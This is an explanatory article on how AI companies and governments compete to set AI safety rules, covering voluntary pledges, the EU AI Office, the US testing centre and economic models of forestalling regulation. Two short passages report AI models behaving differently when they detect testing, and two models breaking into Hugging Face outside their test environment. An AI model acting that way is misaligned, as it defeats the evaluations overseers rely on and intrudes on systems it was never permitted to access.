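# Companies and regulators competing to lead on AI safety

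## Who sets safety rules for AI, and what each side can do

AI companies and governments both try to decide what counts as safe AI. Companies publish promises and safety policies, lobby legislators and spend money on election campaigns. Governments ask for promises, pass laws, test models and occasionally overrule a company. The contest took its present form in 2023, when the White House got public safety pledges from leading AI companies and the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By the end of 2026, the same few companies were covered by voluntary pledges, American state laws and a European law with large fines.

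In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) described states, international organisations and the tech industry competing to set standards in their own interest, and complained that this had mostly produced symbolic declarations. That criticism fits less well now that European regulators can issue fines and some American states have laws on the most capable models. It is still unclear whether voluntary promises and regulation strengthen or weaken each other, since lawmakers can write a promise that companies already keep into law or treat it as a reason not to pass one.

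### Why product law does not settle the matter

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that builds the most capable general AI models. A model is the trained program that a product like ChatGPT runs on. The same model can draft a contract, write software, answer a medical question or, as an "agent", carry out a long task on a computer with little supervision.

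Product regulators are used to testing a product for a stated use, but a frontier model has no single use to test it for. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices containing AI by early 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI. About three-quarters were for radiology. Most were narrow enough for the agency's reviewers to assess, and none used generative AI, the kind that frontier developers sell.

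The tests themselves are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments, found that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that tests before release often fail to predict its behaviour in real use. Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Manufacturers in other safety-critical industries may have to show that their systems meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model.

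Courts also offer a remedy. Tort, contract and criminal law all apply to AI companies, and victims can sue. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a victim would often have to trace the harm to a particular design choice without seeing the company's private records of how it managed the risk. Responsibility is also spread across the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the user. Bengio and colleagues leave open how well liability law will cope, though some of the experts they cite expect it to play a large role.

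Another problem is that courts usually act after the damage is done. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Compensation would be a poor remedy for an attack with such weapons, which is a large part of why the debate is about rules that apply before release.

### What companies bring

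Companies know what data went into training their models, which safety problems came up along the way and how the models did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for decent reasons such as security. They also often have more capable models in-house than those available to the public. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite. The cost had been growing about 3.5-fold a year, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

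An incident in July 2026 shows how much a regulator can depend on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had been the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the EU's AI law, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a corporate blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports his complaint.

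Companies also have more staff and money than regulators. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, a small fraction of what one frontier training run costs.

A company can rewrite its safety policy whenever its managers agree to, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Laws can also fall behind the technology. Some rules, for instance, cover models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. But if regulators wait for better evidence before acting, the harm may happen first.

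Finally, the companies that develop models decide who may use them and whether to grant pre-release access, which lets a government or an external evaluator test a model before the public can use it. (An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or audits the developer's safety work.) The exception is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies are circulating, the developer cannot recall them, and a government would find it very hard to do so.

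None of this gives a company enough reason to use its knowledge for the public's benefit. Much of the harm would fall on third parties, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

### What governments bring

A government can require a company to hand over documents, fine it, get a court order against it or take its product off the market. Rival companies and industry associations can do none of this.

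Governments can also claim to act for the people the rules protect. Rost calls the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, because it went through the European Parliament after extensive public consultation. The companies' commitments have no such authorisation. The developers define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. Even the 2023 pledges came out of talks between White House officials and company executives, without public deliberation or a vote in Congress.

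The contrast is less clean than it looks. Rost still rates the legitimacy of the AI Act as "strained", partly because the law leaves it to private standards bodies to turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications, and nobody elected those bodies. So a government's democratic advantage is strongest when it sets the aim of a rule and gets thinner in the technical detail, which is where company engineers know most. Rost also grants that the leading developers have built more safety infrastructure than any law required of them. (The ratings are one analyst's judgement, as Rost is careful to state.)

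### The public bodies and the industry's own

The **EU AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose, order corrections, and fine the provider, powers that 高 lists article by article. It can also require a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

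The United States has a testing centre for AI rather than a regulator like the EU's. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few days earlier, Lutnick had said that companies would have a place to get a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

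In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI therefore changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Companies work with the center voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and evaluating models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with testing agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its tasks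 also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so part of its job is to oppose some foreign rules.

The US centre for AI safety is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that it had no permanent head and that some of its officials informally answered to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money.

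The **UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** does similar work with about eight times the budget. British ministers set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has no statutory basis. It tests frontier models, publishes reports on what they can do and gives away its testing software.

The **US states** and **Congress** can also make law. The states have produced most of the US legislation aimed at frontier developers, led by California, New York and Illinois. Congress can legislate for the whole country and can displace state laws with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. Whether it should preempt state AI laws is now disputed.

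Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the companies' own body, the **Frontier Model Forum**, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum develops common safety practices, and its members use it to share information about threats. It has no legal power over its members or anyone else.

The open contest between companies and governments is mainly American and European, because most frontier developers are American and the EU has the most comprehensive binding law. The US produced 64.5% of the notable new models of 2024 and China 24.2%, in figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. China also has binding rules, for example on labelling AI-made content, but there the state sets the terms and companies have little room to campaign against it in public.

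### From promise to law

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about safety that no law requires and no court directly enforces, though a consumer-protection agency might still pursue a company that deceives the public about what it does. The commitment that comes up most often is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

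Binding rules are at the other end. They are legal duties backed by fines, court orders or removal from the market. Co-regulation falls between the two, with companies helping to write or apply detailed rules under a law that a public body enforces. The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped draft. The AI Office supervises compliance with the law behind it.

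Binding rules are not necessarily more effective than voluntary commitments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that is legally binding on the states that join, but Csernatoni notes that it lacks strong mechanisms for reporting or enforcement. A company that keeps a voluntary promise to let outsiders test its models may be inspected more closely than one under a binding rule that nobody checks.

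### Three powers

Leadership on AI safety can be split into three powers: writing the rules, checking whether companies follow them, and imposing consequences when they don't. The last two draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Rost cites for the idea that holding someone accountable requires information about what they did, a forum that can make them justify it, and a body that can impose consequences if the justification is inadequate. Checking covers both gathering the information and questioning the company. Writing the rules is a separate power here because the standards for frontier AI are still in dispute, and whoever writes them also decides what gets checked.

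In the United States, one agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets safety standards for cars, crash-tests them, publishes the results and can order a recall.

For a frontier model that AISI tests in London, the developer writes the safety framework, including the level of danger at which it would hold the model back. AISI does some of the checking, but only if the developer gives it access. Rost found that, as of early 2026, the institute could not compel a company to disclose anything, require a change to a model or block a release it considered unsafe. If a developer refused pre-release access, nobody had a duty to tell Parliament or the public.

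## Why companies make safety promises and regulators accept them

No law requires a developer to let AISI test a model before release, and doing so takes time and gives up some secrecy. A developer may still agree because customers, employees and investors prefer a careful company, or because its managers believe in the dangers themselves. It may also agree because a safety promise could change the law it will later face. Economists have studied this political motive since the 1990s, mostly in companies that cut pollution before they were required to.

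### How a promise changes the odds of a law

Suppose a law has an even chance of passing. It would cost a company 100 and give the public safety worth 80 (the numbers are invented). The company's expected cost is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the public's expected benefit is 0.5 × 80 = 40.

Now the company makes a promise that costs 20 to keep and yields safety worth 15. The promise reassures legislators, and the chance of the law drops to 0.2. The company's expected cost is 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, which is 10 less than without the promise. The public gets 80 with probability 0.2 and 15 otherwise, for an expected benefit of 16 + 12 = 28. Making a promise to prevent, delay or weaken a law is called forestalling, and here it leaves the public 12 worse off.

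Safety would fall unless the promise yielded at least 30, twice what it actually yields, since 16 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. The company gains from any promise that costs it less than 30. A promise that cost 25 and yielded 35 would leave both sides better off, so forestalling isn't always bad for the public.

The same promise can also make a law more likely, through what is called the template effect. Legislators may see the company keep its promise, conclude that the rule is workable and copy it into a bill, raising the bill's chance of passing to 0.6. By then the company has hired the testers and written the procedures, so the law would cost it only another 40. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 44, and expected safety is 48 + 6 = 54.

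| | Chance of the law | Company's expected cost | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Promise forestalls the law | 0.2 | 40 | 28 |
| Promise becomes a template | 0.6 | 44 | 54 |

The company does better with the promise than without it in both cases, so an observer can learn little from the promise about which effect is at work. The company would still prefer 40 to 44. It may therefore make a promise in good faith and still lobby against a law that copies it.

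These calculations assume a single company that cares only about its expected cost and keeps its promise whether or not the law passes. They also assume that the law's safety benefit would replace the promise's, and that the law is equally strict in every case. Equal strictness favors the template effect, because a law copied from a company's own practice would probably require less. Such a law would have to yield about 57 for the public to break even. The probabilities are also assumed, and the argument depends on why a promise would change them.

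### Where the threat comes from

Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate a voluntary clean-up, knowing that a law may follow if the talks fail, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and published a further paper on the subject, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). With a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and it generally removes more pollution when the law is more likely. If the threat is strong enough, the agreement can reach the level of clean-up that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

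The invented numbers follow the same pattern. If the law had a 0.9 chance of passing, the company would pay up to 70 for a promise that cut the chance to 0.2. If the chance were only 0.1, a promise could save the company at most 10, so one costing 20 would not be worth making.

Segerson and Miceli treat the probability that the law passes as fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise it by gathering evidence and making the case to legislators, which takes staff time and crowds out other policies. The regulator continues until the benefit of raising the probability a little further no longer exceeds this burden. That benefit depends on how much safety the law would add to what the company already does. In the example, the law would add 80 before the promise and only 65 after it, so the regulator has less reason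 to push for the law once the company has made the promise.

This mechanism alone would cut the chance from 0.5 to only about 0.41, not 0.2, if the regulator's effort gets harder in proportion to the probability it aims for. Expected safety then rises slightly, to 41, but the company's expected cost rises to 61, so it would not make the promise. The harmful kind of forestalling seems to need something else, such as legislators who overestimate the promise's value. Outside checks on promises are therefore important even before any law exists.

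Fleckinger and Glachant get a similar result in general form: if the regulator's only tool is a law, a company's unilateral efforts leave society better off. The result reverses when the regulator would rather negotiate a voluntary agreement. The company then does a little in advance to weaken the threat of a law, and comes to the talks in a stronger position. (If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, the company's efforts make no difference to welfare.)

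*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the threat of public lobbying affects what companies promise. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, and the companies lobby back. Because campaigning is expensive, citizens will settle for less than the law would give them. If a campaign would win them benefits worth 40 but cost 15 to run, a promise worth 25 is enough to prevent it. Companies promise nothing when organising is so hard that citizens wouldn't campaign anyway. They may also promise nothing when organising is very easy, because a promise big enough to prevent a campaign would be too expensive.

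Maxwell and colleagues conclude that when voluntary promises succeed in forestalling regulation, both companies and the public are better off than if the companies had promised nothing and the two sides had fought over regulation. One condition is that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. Another is that the voluntary cut in pollution is binding, for example because the company has built it into its equipment. This second condition fits factories better than AI, because a developer can rewrite its safety framework once the threat of a law has passed, and some developers have weakened theirs.

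Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in American data on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Factories released less per dollar of output in states where more people belonged to two large environmental groups, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation. This is suggestive at best, because such states differ from others in many ways. A federal law also required factories to report their releases from 1987, and the government published the figures. Maxwell and colleagues think this made campaigning easier and the threat of regulation more credible. If they are right, a modest legal duty to disclose strengthened voluntary action.

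The theory also depends on promises reassuring people, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict environmental rules, most of all when every company in the industry took part.

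Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. These participants were more inclined to think someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with lower support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose one, which was associated with higher support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide promises, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop in support of less than 2 points among participants who passed an attention check.

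But Kim and colleagues tested only the general public. Promises meant to forestall regulation could still sway officials and campaigners, who probably have more influence than the public on a subject as technical as AI testing.

### Promises in a race

When several companies could prevent a law by promising to act, each would prefer that the others make the promise. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding makes an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some companies still have reason to join, even though others can free-ride. The few leading AI developers should find it easier to agree than hundreds of manufacturers would, but they are also racing each other.

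*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models that race. Two companies develop a technology over many rounds. In each round, a safe company pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. They share some market income as they go, but most of the money is in a large prize for whoever finishes first. An unsafe winner has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Companies copy the strategies that have paid best for others.

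When the prize is large enough to swamp everything else, the results depend on p and s:

- Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.
- A safe company that meets an unsafe one loses the race and gets almost nothing, so companies end up choosing safety on their own only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, risk-taking is good for everyone by the model's measure. Between the thresholds, companies face a dilemma because they would be better off if all of them were safe, but each has an incentive to be unsafe. Above 78%, companies are safe without any rule.

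Han and colleagues then compared two ways of punishing unsafe conduct by slowing the offender down. Under blanket sanctions, any unsafe company can be punished. Under the other scheme, companies may first offer each other a pledge to be safe, which holds only if both agree. A company that breaks the pledge faces punishment from an outside institution or from the other company, which slows itself down a little by punishing. A company that refuses to pledge can race unsafely without being punished, but it gains little because companies that would have pledged race unsafely against it.

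The pledges beat blanket sanctions when the risk is low and punishment does little harm to the punisher but a lot to the punished, because blanket sanctions then eliminate risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. In the dilemma zone, the pledges also produce more safety across most strengths of punishment, particularly when punishing does the punisher a lot of harm. When the risk is high, the two do about equally well. The best argument for the pledges is that nobody knows the risk very well early in a technology's life. A regulator that knew it could apply sanctions only where they were needed.

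The model gives only weak support for the kind of promise that AI companies usually make. A company in the model is free not to sign, but once it has signed, somebody can punish it for breaking the agreement, so the agreement is closer to a contract than to a voluntary commitment. When punishment is inefficient, companies that sign and then race unsafely begin to survive.

The other weakness is that a disaster in this model hurts only the company that caused it, which is how a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If an AI-assisted attack or accident would mostly harm outsiders, society should want caution at a far lower level of risk, and companies have no reason to consider that difference when they agree on pledges with each other.

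### Paying someone to look

A company can be sanctioned for breaking a safety promise only if someone detects the breach. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to a "regulatory market", a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and developers must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. The private regulator decides whether to invest in good testing tools. In the main example, good tools cost the regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor tools cost nothing and never catch one. Companies see which tools the regulator has before they decide how careful to be.

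Paying regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch discourages them from investing in good tools. A regulator with good tools deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches none and loses 1, while a regulator with poor tools breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to neglecting safety.

Bova and colleagues prefer that the regulator receive the 1.2 in advance and lose it if it misses something it should have caught. A regulator with good tools then makes 0.2, because the companies behave and it keeps the payment, while one with poor tools makes nothing. The payment only has to cover the extra cost of doing the job well. Some regulators in the simulations still become complacent and lower their standards for a while.

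A government regulator that was equally good at detection would stop more of the unsafe conduct, but it would also punish more of the risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, because it never stops monitoring. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer the market, though they grant that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. They also say that pledges between companies cannot replace government targets when outsiders bear the harm.

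Bova and colleagues' scheme still needs a government that can independently find what the private regulators missed. That would be hard for an EU evaluation unit with 36 staff. They also expect companies to pay more to regulators who seem likely to judge them leniently. An external evaluator that depends on a developer for both its fee and its access to the model would have even less reason to be thorough.

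### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers a long test of safety promises with no penalty for breaking them. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

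*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, the chemical industry association's safety and environmental programme. The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as plant safety, waste and dealings with neighbours. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

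King and Lenox compared the pollution records of members and non-members to test whether peer pressure, shared norms and the exchange of good practice could make up for the missing penalties. Lenox later said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for each plant's size and products. Members had reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, based on plants whose membership status changed, found no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

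A comparison like this can mislead, because companies that find pollution hard to cut may have the most reason to join Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 1,523 companies and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used facts about its owner's other plants to predict whether the owner would join. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join but would not directly change emissions from the owner's plant in Louisiana.

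They found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and measured per employee, rose by 7% to 9% relative to that of similar non-members. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year's reduction.

King and Lenox warned that a shared code makes good and bad companies look alike, so a poor performer can join and hide among the rest. They contrasted the chemical industry with the American nuclear power industry, where self-regulation had force because a government regulator backed it. The nuclear industry's own safety body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

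AI safety frameworks share some weaknesses with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, since each developer sets its own targets and usually judges whether it has met them. Developers' claims may be even harder to check. Researchers could test the chemical industry's claims against pollution figures that plants were legally required to report, but no similar public measure exists for the danger of a frontier model.

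### Rivals' costs and capture

A company may support a law because it would burden competitors more than itself, a strategy called raising rivals' costs. In the template case above, the company that made the promise has an expected cost of 44. A rival that made no preparations would still pay 100 if the law passed, so its expected cost rises from 50 to 60. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) lists a milder version as a benefit of voluntary agreements, which companies can use to build environmental skills ahead of their competitors.

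Rules that require a lot of paperwork or testing also tend to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. This gives some support to critics, such as Anthropic's, who suspect a developer's motives when it asks for regulation. But a self-interested company can back a good rule. The rule is better judged by whether its benefits to the public justify the burden on the company's rivals than by the company's motive.

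Regulatory capture occurs when regulation favours the interests of the regulated companies over the public's. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies have an advantage because they are few and each has a lot at stake, whereas members of the public are many, each gains only a little from a stricter rule, and most leave the lobbying to someone else. Regulation therefore ends up weaker than would be best for society, even when nobody breaks a law or lies.

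Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how regulatory capture might happen with general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence policy by helping decide which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen cited advocacy such as lobbying, ten cited the industry's influence over academic research, and nine cited its control of information. Seven cited industry figures' status among officials.

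These are the opinions of a small group, and they don't show that companies captured any particular rule. They do suggest looking for cases where everyone involved has taken a company's definition of a dangerous capability for granted. Such cases are much harder to notice than lobbying against a bill, particularly when only the company has the test results.

### What regulators get out of it

Lack of expertise is probably regulators' strongest reason to accept companies' safety promises. An agency that doesn't yet know how to test a frontier model well would struggle to write a good test into law. If it accepts a developer's own framework, it gets written commitments and may also get some access to the people who understand the model.

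A promise is also quicker than a law. Fleckinger and Glachant show why even a public-spirited regulator would choose a certain but weaker target over a stricter law that may never pass. The regulator also avoids the work of getting the law passed. Delmas and Terlaak add that voluntary agreements let regulators avoid some of the cost and confrontation of conventional rules. For AI, the time saved could matter a lot because developers release new models every few months.

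Officials also have career reasons to accept pledges. A minister can announce pledges within months and take the credit, while a law may come into force under a successor. If the pledges fail, the companies take at least part of the blame. Regulators may therefore not always bargain as hard as the models assume, because an official who wants an announcement has a less credible threat to legislate.

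Governments also compete with each other. A government that fears losing investment or falling behind another country may prefer promises to a law that only its own companies have to obey. It may also want to set the standard that others copy, which is a reason to write rules early. Governments can also side with their companies against another government's rules. The American testing centre, for example, has a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

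### Four predictions

If companies make safety promises to forestall laws, we would expect them to make or expand those promises when a law looks likely, cite them as a reason not to pass it, and weaken them once the law looks unlikely. If a company supported a law that made its own promise compulsory, with real penalties, that would count against this explanation.

If companies' safety promises became a template for later laws, legislators would borrow the tests, documents and definitions that companies already use, and companies that already comply would resist less. The public's gain would then depend on what legislators add, above all outside checks on compliance and penalties for violations.

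If a rule burdens some companies more than others, the industry is likely to split over it. Developers would support duties they already meet and resist those that would change their plans. Companies with small compliance teams, or with open-weight models they can't control after release, would object the most. If a rule exempts small companies, there is less reason to suspect that its supporters want to burden rivals, although it can still favour one large developer over another.

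The last prediction is that promises companies can break without punishment will weaken as competition intensifies, starting with those that are hard to keep, such as a promise to delay a model until it is safe. Promises that are easier to keep, such as a promise to publish a document, should last longer. The clearest evidence against this prediction would be a developer that held back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, with no law or government forcing it to.

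## The White House commitments of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and gave them a month to suggest rules for their industry. The office of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, then worked with the companies on a list of possible commitments, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed. On 21 July President Joe Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

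The companies helped shape the commitments from the start. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, complained that they wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected that the wording was vague because the companies would accept nothing firmer. Administration officials told such critics that the commitments were what they could get in a month.

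On 12 September 2023, eight more companies joined the White House commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

### What the companies promised

The three-page text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the promises under safety, security and trust.

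On safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The testers would check whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or break into computers, whether it could control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to join a forum to develop common standards.

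The companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Each company would limit access to staff who needed the weights for their work and run a programme to detect insider threats. The companies would also offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws.

To build public trust, the companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI to address problems like cancer and climate change.

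Anyone can check whether a company has opened a bounty programme, but "empowering trust and safety teams" is too vague to check. None of the eight commitments specifies a test result that should stop a release. Companies began to address this gap in the Seoul commitments of 2024. The companies also promised nothing about disclosing their training data, paying the creators of copyrighted work or protecting jobs, as Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) pointed out.

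No one was assigned to check whether companies kept their commitments. Axios found no benchmarks for judging this, and the White House could not give a timeline for outside checks or even for self-reporting. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that the promises of third-party oversight did not specify who would do the auditing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, later filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. It argued, among other things, that OpenAI gave too little information about whether it was keeping its reporting commitments.

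People disagreed about how much the promises required of the companies. Mustafa Suleyman, then Inflection's chief executive, told reporters that letting testers try to break a model and then sharing their methods with rivals was "a pretty significant commitment", as quoted in Carrier Management (2023). The law firm Slaughter and May said the companies would have red-teamed their models anyway. A report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said the companies already had commercial reasons to keep the security promises, which protected their intellectual property. If the sceptics were right, even a slight effect on the chance of a law would have made the promises worthwhile for the companies.

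### Which models, and for how long

The July commitments that mention particular models cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies could therefore keep selling all of these models without new tests or a new report.

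The word "current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each release, and the text doesn't make clear which. If it means July 2023, the commitments would cover more and more models as ordinary products overtook GPT-4. If it means the date of each release, they would cover only a model that outperforms every rival's, so a company in second place would have no obligations under them.

The White House changed this wording for the September signatories, many of which were far behind the frontier. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) apply to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Without the change, some of these companies might never have released a model that the commitments covered. But the change also had the odd result that a modest new model from Stability AI would be covered, while a stronger one from Amazon that only matched GPT-4 would not.

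In both versions, the companies "intend" to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Officials planning a law can read this as a temporary measure until the law takes effect, while companies can read it as an assurance that they won't have to follow both the promises and the law. The clause sets no deadline for regulation and no consequence if it never arrives. It also doesn't specify whose regulations count, which matters to companies that sell the same model in Europe and California.

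In its introduction to the July text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The list itself is less definite, and describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

### How well the companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. One criterion, for example, is whether a company's bug bounty programme covers its AI systems. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every criterion. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the criterion required, so leaks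 and news reports did not count. Where a criterion concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The other nine companies scored between 37% and 53%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

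| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

(Wang and colleagues give the last figure as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference is Palantir, which gets zero in their text and full marks in their table of scores. With Palantir at zero, 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing on protecting weights.)

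The 92% for marking AI content is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got all four points. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the score for any other commitment. On public reporting, where the score was 64%, all 16 companies described what their models could do, as sellers normally do, but only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

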